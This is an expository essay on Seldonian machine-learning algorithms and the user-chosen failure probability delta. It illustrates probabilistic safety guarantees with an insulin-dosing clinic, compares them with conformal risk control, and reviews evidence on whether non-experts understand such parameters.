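# User-Chosen Confidence Levels and Multiple Constraints in Probabilistic Safety Guarantees

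## How a user-specified safety guarantee works

A machine learning algorithm takes in data and returns a model. Designers usually choose a measure of performance, called the objective, and have the algorithm search for the model that scores best on it. A model can score very well and still behave in ways its users would never accept. One that predicts grades may be accurate overall while overestimating men's grades and underestimating women's. One that recommends doses of medicine may keep blood sugar near normal on most days while causing dangerously low blood sugar in more patients.

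A user could prevent this by restricting the search to safe models, but would need to know beforehand which models are safe. The other common remedy is to subtract a penalty for bad behaviour from the objective, multiplied by a weight λ that the user has to choose. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, illustrate the difficulty of choosing λ with invented data on job applicants. They penalised the gap between two groups in average prediction error, and wanted a gap of at most 0.1. A weight of about 4.9 achieved this on average, but they could find that number only from plots that required far more data than a real user would normally have. Even a well-chosen weight gives no assurance on a small data set, where the gap in the sample may be near zero by luck.

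Their alternative lets the user specify the unwanted behaviour and the highest acceptable probability that the algorithm will return a model that shows it. They call algorithms that keep to such limits Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, the character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* who forecasts the future in probabilities. An earlier version of the work, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), explains that the guarantee is probabilistic because, in general, nobody can guarantee that a machine learning system will never misbehave. The algorithm has to infer a model's future behaviour from a finite sample, which may be unrepresentative.

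### The Seldonian problem

In the standard approach the algorithm looks for a model θ that maximises an objective f(θ). Thomas and colleagues move the search up a level. The designer looks for an algorithm a, within a set A of possible algorithms, that solves

maximise f(a) over a in A, subject to Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every i from 1 to n.

Here D is the whole data set and a(D) is the model that algorithm a returns when it runs on D. Each constraint function gᵢ measures one kind of undesirable behaviour, on a scale where zero or less is acceptable. Each δᵢ is a failure probability, the maximum allowed chance that the algorithm returns a model with gᵢ above zero. Thomas and colleagues call δᵢ a "confidence level", a term statisticians ordinarily use for 1 − δᵢ. There can be any number n of constraints, each with its own δᵢ.

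The only random part of the constraint is D, which includes any random numbers the algorithm uses. If the clinic or the bank had collected its data in another month, it would have had different records, and the algorithm would have returned a different model. Once the algorithm has returned a model, that model either meets the constraint or does not, so δ describes the procedure rather than any one model it returns.

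The constraints apply to the algorithm rather than to individual models because searching over many models can raise the chance of returning an unsafe one. Thomas and colleagues consider a more obvious formulation, in which the algorithm admits every model that looks safe on the data at confidence 1 − δ and then picks the best performer among them. Each unsafe model has its own chance of looking safe by accident, and the search may pick one that did. With |Θ| models to choose from, the probability of ending up with an unsafe one can be as high as min{1, δ|Θ|}, which reaches 1 with twenty models at δ = 0.05.

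Designers can rarely find the best possible algorithm in this sense. An algorithm therefore qualifies as Seldonian if it satisfies all the probability constraints and is designed to do well on f, even if it is not the best possible.

### A clinic and its dosing model

Suppose a clinic treats people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies produce too little insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. The patients inject insulin before meals, and a small model, a bolus calculator, recommends how much:

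dose = (carbohydrate in the meal) / CR + (blood sugar − target) / CF.

Someone has to tune the numbers CR and CF. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, which does damage over the years. Too much causes low blood sugar. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Example* on diabetes treatment, a tutorial for software from the same research group, lists effects of low blood sugar ranging from sweating and palpitations to confusion, coma and death.

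The clinic has a model in use and 2,000 records, each covering one day for a different patient. It wants to learn a better model from them, on three conditions:

- Constraint 1: low blood sugar becomes no more common. g₁(θ) = Pr(low under θ) − Pr(low under the current model).
- Constraint 2: high blood sugar becomes no more common. g₂(θ) = Pr(high under θ) − Pr(high under the current model).
- Constraint 3: error rates for men and women differ by at most 0.05. g₃(θ) = |error rate for men − error rate for women| − 0.05.

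A recommendation counts as an error when it differs by more than an agreed amount from the dose a specialist works out from the same record. The 0.05 in constraint 3 is a tolerance, the largest gap the clinic will accept. It is part of g₃ and is separate from δ₃, which limits how often the procedure may return a model whose true gap exceeds 0.05. The two can be the same number, but a clinic might want a loose tolerance with a very small δ, or the reverse.

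For constraints 1 and 2, the staff need no further formula. *Advanced Topics*, a tutorial from the University of Massachusetts (UMass), explains that it is enough to recognise a bad outcome and label it 1, and to label every other outcome 0. The difference between the two models' average labels is then an estimate of g. The clinic could also replace the current model's rate with a fixed number p, for example to require that low blood sugar occur on no more than 2 per cent of days.

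### Splitting, selecting, testing

UMass' *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* describes the most common design, which starts by dividing the data into candidate data, D₁, and safety data, D₂. In their regression algorithms, Thomas and colleagues put 20 per cent of the data into D₁ and 80 per cent into D₂, which would give the clinic 400 and 1,600 records. There is no settled rule for choosing the split. The algorithm needs enough candidate data to pick a good model and enough safety data to confirm that the model is safe.

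In the next step, candidate selection, the algorithm uses D₁ alone to pick a single model, the candidate. It picks the best performer among the models it predicts will pass the test that follows, because the best performer overall will often fail. To make this prediction, it computes the test's bound from D₁, but uses the size of the safety data in the calculation. These predictions tend to be too optimistic when performance and safety conflict, because a search through many models favours those that happen to look safe on D₁. To compensate, the UMass tutorial doubles the width of the allowance for chance, a remedy it calls a hack.

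The safety test then uses D₂ to compute an upper confidence bound on each gᵢ for the candidate. Each bound is at least as large as the true gᵢ with probability at least 1 − δᵢ. If every bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns No Solution Found.

The guarantee comes entirely from this last step. The candidate can come from a sophisticated search or a guess, as long as the safety data played no part in choosing it. If they did, a model could be selected because it happened to do well on those data, then pass the test for the same reason. A user can therefore test a model from an outside supplier, but the test can only accept or reject it. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) makes the related criticism that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but cannot regulate one trained by another algorithm.

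In their insulin experiment, Thomas and colleagues avoided splitting the data by drawing up a short list of candidates in advance and testing all of them on all the data, but this requires a smaller δ for each test. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) still uses the split and applies the same sequence, including the No Solution Found output, to a method for training language models on human judgements.

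### Two upper confidence bounds

Let Z₁, …, Z_m be the m measurements that the safety data supply, each an unbiased estimate of g for the candidate. The first bound that Thomas and colleagues use comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

U = (1/m) Σ Zⱼ + b √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) ).

The bound is the sample average plus an allowance for chance that depends on b, the difference between the largest and smallest values the measurements can take. It holds for any distribution and any number of measurements, m, if the measurements are independent draws from the same distribution and b is correct. An algorithm that relies on this bound can be fully Seldonian.

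The second bound comes from Student's t statistic:

U = Z̄ + (σ̂ / √m) · t(1 − δ, m − 1).

Z̄ is again the sample average, σ̂ is the sample standard deviation (with m − 1 in the denominator), and t(1 − δ, m − 1) is the 100(1 − δ)th percentile of the t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. The allowance now depends on the observed variation in the measurements rather than their possible range.

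The choice between Hoeffding's allowance and the t allowance can decide the outcome. Suppose, for simplicity, that the clinic can tell for each of its 1,600 safety records whether each model's dose would have led to low blood sugar. Z is 1 where only the candidate's dose would have, −1 where only the current model's would have, and 0 otherwise. If Z is 1 in 48 records and −1 in 112, the average is −0.04, so the candidate looks safer by four percentage points in this sample. At δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's allowance, with b = 2, is about 0.061. The bound is then +0.021, which is above zero, so the result is No Solution Found. The standard deviation is about 0.314, so the t allowance is about 0.013. With that allowance the bound is −0.027, which is below zero, so the candidate passes constraint 1.

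The tighter t bound is exact only if the sample average follows a normal distribution. By the central limit theorem, the average is approximately normal when m is large, but the theorem doesn't guarantee how close the approximation is for a given m. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it relies on assumptions like this one, which are reasonable but not strictly true. They defend such algorithms on the grounds that strictly Seldonian ones can need an impractical amount of data, and that medical research routinely relies on t-tests. The Seldonian Toolkit's tutorial on credit risk describes its own algorithms as technically quasi-Seldonian because they use the t-test.

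The approximation is weakest when events are rare and data are scarce, which is also when the stakes are highest for the clinic. If a candidate causes one extra low for every 100 patients and prevents none, a safety test on only 50 records has about a 60 per cent chance of including no extra lows. Every Z is then zero, so the standard deviation and the t bound are also zero, and the unsafe candidate passes at a nominal δ of 0.05. Hoeffding's bound on the same records would be about 0.35, far too high to pass. With 1,600 records, a sample with no extra lows almost never occurs.

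Real dosing records show what happened after the dose the patient took, not what another dose would have done. Thomas and colleagues handle this with importance sampling, which gives a recorded day more weight if the new model would have been more likely than the old one to choose that day's settings, and less weight if it would have been less likely. The weighted measurements usually vary more, so the bounds get looser. The method also needs records that cover a variety of settings. If the clinic has only ever used one pair of values for CR and CF, its data cannot show how any other pair would perform. Constraint 3 doesn't have this problem, because the clinic can compare any model's recommendation with the specialist's dose.

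But constraint 3 contains an absolute value, so a simple average will not estimate g₃. The algorithm can instead put a confidence interval around each error rate and use the intervals to calculate an upper bound on g₃. If the rate for men lies between 0.10 and 0.12 and the rate for women between 0.11 and 0.14, the difference lies between −0.04 and 0.01, so its absolute value is at most 0.04. Subtracting the tolerance of 0.05 gives an upper bound of −0.01, and the candidate passes. Both intervals must contain the true rates with joint probability 1 − δ₃, so each needs a confidence level somewhat higher than 1 − δ₃.

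### Who chooses what

The user chooses the constraint functions, any tolerances inside them, and a δ for each function. The designer typically chooses the objective, the set of algorithms to consider, what the data will include, the kind of bound, and the range of constraint functions the algorithm can accept. The designer also has to let users express a constraint without knowing the constraint function's value for any model.

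Hoag, Kostas and colleagues (2023) built such an interface in *Seldonian Toolkit*, a software package with a graphical editor for constraints. Their sample constraint requires that the rates of positive decisions for men and women differ by no more than 0.15, with δ = 0.001. They envision doctors or hiring managers supplying the constraints and the values of δ, and software engineers, who may know little about medicine or machine learning, running the algorithm.

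Thomas and colleagues wanted this division because people who apply machine learning to critical problems are often experts in their own field and not in statistics. A doctor knows what blood sugar level is dangerously low, but cannot be expected to know which model settings would cause it. Their case is most convincing for the tolerance, which has the same units as the thing it limits. A user can judge an error gap of 0.05 without analysing any data, whereas a sensible value of λ depends on the size of the model's errors. The same reasoning does not apply to δ, which has no units and refers to data sets that the clinic will never collect.

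The user is still responsible for identifying harms, because the framework offers no protection against those the user never thought to specify. A user who runs a quasi-Seldonian algorithm also relies on the designer's assumptions, perhaps without knowing what they are, so Thomas and colleagues want designers to state them openly.

### When the answer is No Solution Found

If the algorithm returns No Solution Found, the clinic keeps using its current model. Formally, Thomas and colleagues add No Solution Found to the set of possible outputs and define gᵢ to be zero or less for it, so returning it never counts as a violation. An algorithm that always returned No Solution Found would therefore be Seldonian but useless, and the objective has to penalise that behaviour.

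The stipulation is harmless for constraints 1 and 2 because both compare the new model with the current one, and keeping the current one cannot make low or high blood sugar more common. Constraint 3, however, sets an absolute limit. If the current model's error rates for men and women differ by 0.08, No Solution Found leaves in place a model that breaks the clinic's rule, but this does not count as a failure under the formal guarantee. Constraints 1 and 2 have a milder version of the same weakness, because they allow low blood sugar to remain frequent if it is frequent now.

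When the algorithm returns No Solution Found, safety depends on the dosing method the clinic uses instead. A new clinic with no dosing model could not accept that result, because its patients would still need insulin before dinner. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their formulation may not be viable where a decision other than No Solution Found is required.

The output also doesn't give a reason for the refusal. The clinic may have too few records, or it may have asked for something impossible. Constraints 1 and 2 could well conflict, since more insulin means fewer blood sugar highs but more lows. If the current model already has the best available balance, no amount of data will produce a replacement that passes both. UMass lists making the refusal more informative as an open problem.

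## What delta means and what it leaves out

Before the algorithm runs, the clinic has to enter a value of δ for each constraint. Suppose it enters 0.05 for constraint 1, which requires that low blood sugar become no more common. Thomas and colleagues explain this value by imagining that someone draws many complete data sets from the same source as the clinic's and runs the algorithm once on each. At most about 5 per cent of the runs should return a model with g₁ above zero. Runs that end in No Solution Found stay in the total and count as safe.

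The proof takes a few lines. Let θ be the candidate and U the upper confidence bound from the safety test. The algorithm can return a violating model only if g(θ) is above zero while U is zero or less, and in that case U lies below g(θ). A valid bound falls below the true value with probability at most δ, so

Pr(the algorithm returns a model with g > 0) = Pr(g(θ) > 0 and U ≤ 0) ≤ Pr(U < g(θ)) ≤ δ.

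*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* uses the same argument to prove its guarantee for language models.

Anyone can carry out the repetitions with synthetic data. UMass' *Plotting* fits a line whose mean squared error must lie between 1.25 and 2.0, with δ = 0.1 for each end of the range. The researchers ran the algorithm on 1,000 data sets at each of twelve sizes, from 32 to 65,536 records, and evaluated the returned models on far more data than the algorithm had used. The failure rate never rose above 0.005. So δ is an upper limit on the failure rate, and the actual rate can be far lower. It was lower here probably because candidate selection looks for models that are predicted to pass the safety test, so few candidates that violate a constraint reach it.

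### Patients, models and amounts of harm

A δ₁ of 0.05 means that the algorithm has at most a 5 per cent chance of returning a model that violates constraint 1. It is not a patient's chance of being harmed, which depends on the rates in g₁. If the current dosing model leads to low blood sugar on 4 per cent of days, then any model that meets constraint 1 leads to it on at most 4 per cent of days, whether δ₁ is 0.05 or 0.001. If the algorithm returns a model that violates the constraint, the whole clinic gets it, so a δ₁ of 0.05 does not mean that one patient in twenty is harmed.

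δ is also not the probability that the model now on the clinic's computer is unsafe, since that model either meets the constraint or does not. For this reason, Thomas and colleagues rejected a formulation that assigned the probability to the model itself. The staff may still reasonably want a degree of belief that their model is safe, but that would depend on how often candidates are unsafe before testing, and δ contains no information about that.

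Users could also mistake δ for the amount of harm they are allowing, which the tolerance inside g sets. They could more easily overlook that δ does not limit how badly a model that passes the safety test may break the rule. Protection against serious violations comes largely from the amount of data. With the clinic's t bound, δ₁ = 0.05 and the standard deviation of 0.314 from the earlier example, a candidate exactly on the borderline passes about 5 per cent of the time, however many records there are. A candidate that adds one low for every 100 days passes about 2.4 per cent of the time if the safety test has 100 records, and about 0.2 per cent of the time if it has 1,600.

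### The share of returned models that are unsafe

δ is a share of all runs, including those that end in No Solution Found. A clinic that has received a model knows that its run did not end that way, so a δ of 5 per cent does not imply that 5 per cent of returned models are unsafe.

Suppose that in 1,000 runs at δ = 0.05 the candidate is unsafe 900 times. The safety test wrongly passes 5 per cent of those, or 45. Safe candidates can fail too, if the data are too few to confirm that they are safe. Suppose only 10 of the 100 safe candidates pass:

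| | Unsafe candidate | Safe candidate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model returned | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| No Solution Found | 855 | 90 | 945 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The algorithm returned an unsafe model in 4.5 per cent of runs, so the guarantee holds, but 45 of the 55 models it returned (82 per cent) are unsafe. If 90 safe candidates had passed instead of 10, the failure probability would still be 4.5 per cent, but the algorithm would have returned 135 models, of which 33 per cent would be unsafe.

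In general,

share of returned models that are unsafe ≤ δ / (share of runs that return a model).

If the algorithm returns a model in 80 per cent of runs, a δ of 0.05 means that at most 6.25 per cent of the returned models are unsafe. If it returns a model in only 5.5 per cent of runs, up to 91 per cent of the returned models could be unsafe with the same δ.

The example is deliberately harsh. All 45 of those unsafe candidates would pass only if nearly all 900 lay just over the borderline, and a working candidate selection step should not produce so many unsafe candidates. The danger is greatest when the user's demand is close to impossible. If no available model meets a constraint, the algorithm may still return a model in up to 5 per cent of runs, and every one of those models is unsafe. Thomas and colleagues illustrate an impossible demand with invented data on job applicants, where no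 model can keep both the average predictions and the average errors similar for the two groups. They expect a Seldonian algorithm to return No Solution Found with high probability. That result is correct, but its high probability is little help to a user who receives a model instead.

The toolkit's own material does not consistently distinguish between failures as a share of all runs and failures as a share of returned models. Seldonian Toolkit defines the failure rate as the probability that a solution is unsafe despite having passed the safety test, which could mean either. Seldonian ML's *Tutorial D*, the lesson on credit risk, first calculates the rate among runs that returned a solution, but later counts No Solution Found as safe. Only the share of all runs can properly be compared with δ. The ambiguity does not affect the tutorial's result, because the Seldonian algorithm had no failures.

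That result does less to validate the guarantee than the tutorial suggests, because there were only 50 runs at each data size. A true failure rate of nearly 6 per cent would still produce no failures in 50 runs about one time in twenty. The tutorial also treats its original 1,000 records as the whole population and draws the repeated data sets from them. A clinic could do the same with its own records to estimate how often the algorithm returns a model and, from that, the approximate ceiling on the unsafe share.

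### Guarantees with two probabilities

Constraint functions often contain a probability of their own. Thomas and colleagues describe a neural network that classifies tumours as benign or malignant. The user might define g to be zero or less when the chance of mistaking a malignant tumour for a benign one, a false negative, is at most 0.1 per cent. With δ = 0.05, the guarantee is then

Pr over training data [ Pr over patients (false negative) ≤ 0.001 ] ≥ 0.95.

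The inner probability concerns the next patient, with the model held fixed, while the outer one concerns the data that produced the model. Thomas and colleagues compare their guarantees to "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard way of stating what a learning algorithm can achieve. "Approximately" refers to a permitted amount of error, and "probably" to the chance that the training data lead the algorithm to a result within that error.

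A hospital that wants fewer missed tumours has to lower the 0.001. Lowering δ to 0.01 leaves the permitted rate where it was and makes it less likely that the algorithm returns a model that exceeds it. Multiplying the two numbers gives nothing useful, but together they do limit the average. Suppose the method the hospital falls back on after No Solution Found also meets the 0.1 per cent limit. In the worst case, every model that broke the limit would miss every malignant tumour, and the average false-negative rate over many training sets would be

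0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.051.

A 0.1 per cent guarantee thus allows an average of about 5 per cent. In practice, the real average should be much lower, because a model that missed every tumour would almost never pass the safety test. However, the guarantee does not cover this lower average, which depends on the test and the data.

### Limits on the average

Conformal methods, a family of techniques that use past cases to calibrate a model's output, usually limit the average directly. *Conformal Policy Control* does this for systems that choose actions, with a user-chosen limit α on the expected loss. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, writes the general form as

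E[ ℓ(Xₙ₊₁, Yₙ₊₁; θ̂) ] ≤ α,

where ℓ is the loss on a new case and θ̂ is a setting chosen from n earlier ones. The expectation covers all n + 1 cases, so one average takes in both the next patient and the luck of the calibration data. Seldonian guarantees keep them separate.

*CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, shows how the basic version works. Each document has a loss between 0 and 1, and raising a setting λ can never increase it. The method chooses the smallest λ for which

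(total loss on the n calibration documents + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 is the worst possible loss on the next document. With 999 calibration documents and α = 0.05, the total loss can be as high as 49. A high-probability limit is stricter. If each loss is 0 or 1, λ is fixed in advance, and δ = 0.05, the total can be at most 39 under the t bound and 11 under Hoeffding's bound.

*CARE* uses the average limit for hallucinations (unsupported statements in a summary). For omissions, it has to choose from a two-dimensional grid of settings, and it uses Learn Then Test, whose guarantee holds with high probability. *Conformal Policy Control* compares its own average-based method with Learn Then Test on the task of filtering false claims out of answers to medical questions. The average-based method kept at least as many true claims as Learn Then Test, and often many more. The paper attributes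 Learn Then Test's caution to the bounds it needs for a high-probability guarantee.

The extra caution protects against a different kind of failure. An average limit of 0.1 per cent would allow half of all calibration sets to produce a false-negative rate of 0.2 per cent, as long as the other half produced a rate of zero. A tolerance of 0.1 per cent with δ = 0.05 would rule that out, but it would allow one calibration set in twenty to produce a rate of 10 per cent, which the average limit forbids. An average limit of α does imply a weak high-probability limit, because the chance that the rate reaches some value t is at most α/t. With α = 0.001, at most 5 per cent of calibration sets can produce a rate of 2 per cent or more.

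*Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) suggests that a limit that holds with probability 1 − δ over the calibration data may be more relevant in practice than one that holds on average. That seems right for a clinic that collects its data once and keeps using the result. A supplier that calibrates separate models for hundreds of clinics might reasonably care more about the average. Neither kind of limit shows whether a particular dose is safe for a particular patient. *Conformal Policy Control* acknowledges that its own guarantee, though natural for deciding whether to deploy a system across a population, is less informative about individual decisions.

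### A misleading name

A user who understands all of this could still enter the wrong number, because the toolkit and the tutorials, like Thomas and colleagues, often call δ the confidence level. Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian Interface GUI documentation* uses that name for the value the user must enter for each constraint. UMass' *Seldonian Algorithms* also calls δ the confidence level, then defines it as the maximum probability of returning a violating solution. In UMass' *Coding Environment Setup*, a comment in the sample code mentions "a confidence level delta", and the next lines set both values to 0.1. Within a few sentences, Hoag and colleagues call δ the required confidence level, then the acceptable probability of violation, and then equate δ = 0.001 with 99.9 per cent confidence.

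Some of the lessons make the conversion clear. One Seldonian Toolkit lesson explains that a required probability of 0.9 means δ = 0.1, and in *Tutorial D* the required confidence is 0.95 and the user later types 0.05. But someone who has read only the interface documentation and knows "confidence level" from an ordinary statistics course could easily type 0.95.

This would allow the algorithm to return a violating model in up to 95 per cent of runs. In the clinic's safety test, the t allowance would change from +0.013 to −0.013, so the bound would lie below the sample average instead of above it. A candidate that led to one more low per 100 days in the safety data would have a bound of about −0.003 and pass. Hoeffding's allowance would stay positive but shrink from 0.061 to 0.008. The calculation would still work, because δ can be any number from 0 to 1, and the user would see only that the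 algorithm returned models more often. A user who raised the "confidence level" from 0.05 to 0.10 to be more careful would make a smaller version of the same mistake.

### Risks outside δ

Even a correctly entered δ limits only errors that come from an unrepresentative sample. The proof takes g, the source of the data, and the validity of the bound as given.

Constraint 1 counts every episode of low blood sugar equally, so a new dosing model could lower g₁ by replacing many mild episodes with a few that end in coma. Even setting δ₁ to one in a million would not prevent this. Severity should be handled in the definition of g, as Thomas and colleagues did in their insulin experiment by giving dangerously low readings particularly large penalties.

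The guarantee also applies only to the population that supplied the data. Suppose a new model makes lows less common by 2 percentage points among adults and more common by 3 points among teenagers. If a fifth of the clinic's patients are teenagers, g₁ is −0.01 and the model meets the constraint. If the clinic takes over a youth service and the share rises to half, g₁ becomes +0.005, although the model has not changed.

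HC-RLHF, the language-model method, assumes that prompts after deployment follow the same distribution as those in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* acknowledges that this may fail, because harmful prompts that were once rare may become common and users may rephrase requests to avoid detection. The assumption is hard to defend for a public chatbot because some users look for weaknesses. Hoag and colleagues point to Seldonian algorithms designed for cases where training and deployment data differ. For its own guarantees, *Conformal Policy Control* suggests monitoring for shifts and recalibrating when they occur.

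False statistical assumptions can do as much damage. The clinic's 1,600 safety records come from 1,600 different patients. Suppose they had come from 16 patients, with 100 days each, and measurements from the same patient had a correlation of 0.1. The standard error of the sample average would then be about 3.3 times what the t formula gives, and a borderline candidate would pass about 31 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent.

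Thomas and colleagues warn designers against relabeling a quasi-Seldonian algorithm as Seldonian merely by adding assumptions, for example by declaring that the method is only for data where the t-test is exact. HC-RLHF's main theorem comes close to this, because its guarantee, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, assumes that the cost estimates are normally distributed. The paper offers Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative for bounded estimates, but the t-test version is quasi-Seldonian by the 2019 definition.

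HC-RLHF also relies on a learned measure of harm. Its constraint function, g, is the average cost of the model's responses minus a threshold. The costs come from a second model, the cost model, which is trained on people's judgements of which of two responses is more harmful. The proof shows that the safety test estimates the average cost without bias. But if the cost model rates some dangerous medical advice as harmless, that error is part of g, and a larger safety test would estimate g more precisely without correcting the error.

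The cost model learns only from differences between the costs of two responses, so adding 10 to every cost would fit the judgements equally well. Safe RLHF, an earlier method, had extra training terms that pushed costs up for harmful responses and down for harmless ones. HC-RLHF omits these terms, so nothing in its training objective makes zero the boundary between harmful and harmless. If a user sets the threshold at zero with δ = 0.1, the failure probability is precise, but it is unclear what level of harm a cost of zero represents.

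A decision-maker therefore needs to know how far to trust the whole argument, as well as the probability stated inside it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, draw this distinction for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. They compare it to a weather forecast, where a forecaster predicts a sunny day and their past record gives a separate figure for how far to trust such predictions. In a seven-part fragment of a safety case, they found that 95 per cent confidence in the overall claim required about 99.3 per cent confidence in each part.

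One of Barrett and colleagues' two methods adds up the doubts, and the clinic could do the same. Suppose the staff are 95 per cent confident in each of four things: that g captures the harm they care about, that their patients will not change much, that the statistical assumptions hold, and that the measurements are accurate. Their doubts total 20 percentage points. Before the run, a δ of 0.05 raises the total to 25. Cutting δ to 0.001 lowers it only to 20.1, so the staff would gain more from checking the assumptions. Barrett and colleagues caution that such confidence figures are hard to justify, and that their result applies to arguments in which every part must hold. They think several independent lines of support for the same claim might ease the requirement.

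## Whether non-experts understand a failure probability

Thomas and colleagues propose a division of labour in which a doctor at the clinic enters δ, usually without a statistician present. They promise that users can limit the probability of undesirable behaviour "easily", meaning without additional data analysis. Entering δ meets that standard, since anyone can type 0.05 without looking at any records. But the doctor may not understand what δ means, and a doctor who misunderstands it will get a valid guarantee of something other than what they intended.

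### What the designers argued and tested

The designers prefer tolerances to penalty weights because of an argument about units, which they did not test on people and which does not extend to δ, since δ has no unit. In their 2019 paper, they measured how often each algorithm returned a model and how often that model broke a constraint, over 250 trials with students' grades and 200 with simulated diabetes patients. They acted as the user themselves in these experiments.

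Thomas and colleagues report that people are commonly confused about which terms in the probability constraint are random. They address this with a thought experiment about many complete data sets, but their explanation can also mislead. They write that at most about 100δ per cent "of the resulting solutions (models)" would behave badly, which sounds like a share of the models that users receive. The statement is correct only because No Solution Found counts as a solution, which they explain two pages later.

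Hoag and colleagues write that six groups of computer science graduate students at the University of Massachusetts were applying their toolkit to different problems and giving feedback, but they do not report the feedback. Such students resemble the software engineers in the plan more than the doctors and hiring managers. The toolkit gives those domain experts a good deal of help with the constraint, including drag-and-drop building blocks, five ready-made definitions of fairness and a tutorial, but for δ they just supply a number.

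The evidence available here on whether non-experts understand a failure probability is indirect. It comes from research on fairness rules, confidence intervals and privacy parameters, related concepts that people find hard to interpret. A direct test would check whether doctors can explain what a guarantee with a δ of 0.05 means.

### Understanding the rule

People cannot judge the probability of breaking a rule unless they understand the rule. *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann et al., 2020) tested whether the general public understands some of the rules researchers use. The first study had 147 participants, whose education and ethnicity roughly matched the US census. In one version, a hiring manager had to ensure that women's share of the job offers equalled their share of the applicants. This rule is demographic parity. The toolkit's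 sample constraint uses the same idea but adds a tolerance of 0.15 and a δ.

Participants answered nine questions, such as whether the rule always lets the manager send offers only to the most qualified applicants. Seven of the questions had only two possible answers, so someone who guessed throughout would get about four right. The average score was 6.2, less than halfway from a guesser's score to a perfect one.

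Some participants used their own idea of fairness instead of the rule. Those who said they applied only the rule averaged 7.09, while those who said they used their own ideas averaged 4.90, not far above guessing. A doctor who reads δ as a patient's chance of harm similarly replaces an unfamiliar quantity with the one that matters at work. Participants' confidence that they could apply the rule was only moderately related to their scores (a rank correlation of 0.39).

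The second study gave each of 349 people one of four rules, this time with pictures. People found one rule, which compared how often qualified men and qualified women were turned down, significantly harder to understand than the others. That rule is based on the false-negative rate, the same rate the hospital would want to limit in the tumour example. People with more education understood the rules better. Those who understood less also tended to express less dislike of the rule they had read. This is a problem for any framework that relies on users to object to a badly written constraint, because users who don't understand the constraint may be less likely to object.

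This evidence is more relevant to writing g than to setting δ. Saha and colleagues avoided numerical and statistical wording because it can confuse a general audience. The average reader lost nearly a third of the marks on the rule alone, and adding a probability is unlikely to make the rule easier to understand.

### Reading a confidence interval

The safety test uses a confidence bound, so mistakes about confidence intervals carry over more directly to δ. The best-known evidence is *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (2014), by Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues. They showed a 95 per cent interval from an invented experiment to 120 psychology researchers, 442 first-year students and a smaller group of master's students, and asked which of six statements about it were true. All six were false, but both researchers and students accepted more than three on average. The researchers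 did hardly better than first-year students who had never studied statistical inference.

One of the false statements was that the true mean had a 95 per cent probability of lying in that particular interval. The corresponding belief at the clinic is that the model it has just received has a 95 per cent chance of being safe.

*The interpretation of scholars' interpretations of confidence intervals* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2016) argues that the questionnaire could not distinguish firm false beliefs from guesses, because it contained no correct statements and required an answer to every item. The paper also disputes that all six statements were misreadings. The researchers ran their own version with two correct statements added, and asked master's students which items they would have skipped if they could. First-year students accepted correct and incorrect statements equally often.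 After the researchers removed the answers to items the master's students would have skipped, those students accepted correct statements more often than incorrect ones.

The criticism weakens the headline figure, but it gives interface designers little reason to expect that users can set δ well. A user who doesn't know what the 95 per cent refers to is as poorly placed to set it as one who misunderstands it. The participants were also academics and students reading a finished result, whereas someone setting δ has to think about the repetitions before there is any result.

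### Explaining a privacy parameter

A larger body of evidence comes from differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics about a group while limiting what they reveal about any one member. The algorithm adds random noise to the results, and a parameter ε controls how much. If D and D′ are two data sets that differ in one person's record, then for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(A(D′) ∈ S).

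A smaller ε means more noise and stronger protection. Like δ, ε has no unit and limits what a random process can do in the worst case. But ε limits a ratio between two probabilities, so someone has to convert it before a lay reader can use it. Unlike the clinic's doctors, participants in most of the studies decide whether to hand over their data under an ε that somebody else has set.

Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, studied how people respond to descriptions of differential privacy that contain no numbers. They collected more than 70 descriptions from companies, government agencies, news outlets and academic papers, and condensed them into six typical ones. Across two surveys, 2,424 people imagined being asked to share their salary or their medical records. The descriptions raised people's expectations of protection, but the kinds of leak they expected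 protection from varied with the description, and some of those expectations would be wrong for some systems. None of the six made people more willing to share. When the researchers instead told people how likely particular leaks were, willingness rose as the risk fell. Deciding whether to share data is very different from setting δ, but the results are a reason not to replace δ with a phrase such as "safe with high confidence", which readers would interpret as whatever kind of safety they had in mind.

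Franzen, Nuñez von Voigt and colleagues (2022), in *Am I Private and If So, how Many?*, put the number back. They converted ε into a worst-case probability that someone can tell whether a person's data were included:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−ε)).

With ε = 0.1 this gives 0.525. The researchers showed 343 people in the United States a notice from an imaginary ride-sharing app. One version used only words. The other six gave the risk as 52 per cent or 26 out of 50, and showed that figure alone, with the 50 per cent chance of a correct guess if the person shared nothing, or with the chance that nothing would leak. Each person then judged four statements true or false.

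People understood the facts about as well from the numbers as from the words, but they were less confident that they had understood. With several of the notices, including the one in words, people with weaker number skills were more confident than their understanding justified. Franzen and colleagues worry that such people are less likely to look for the further information they need.

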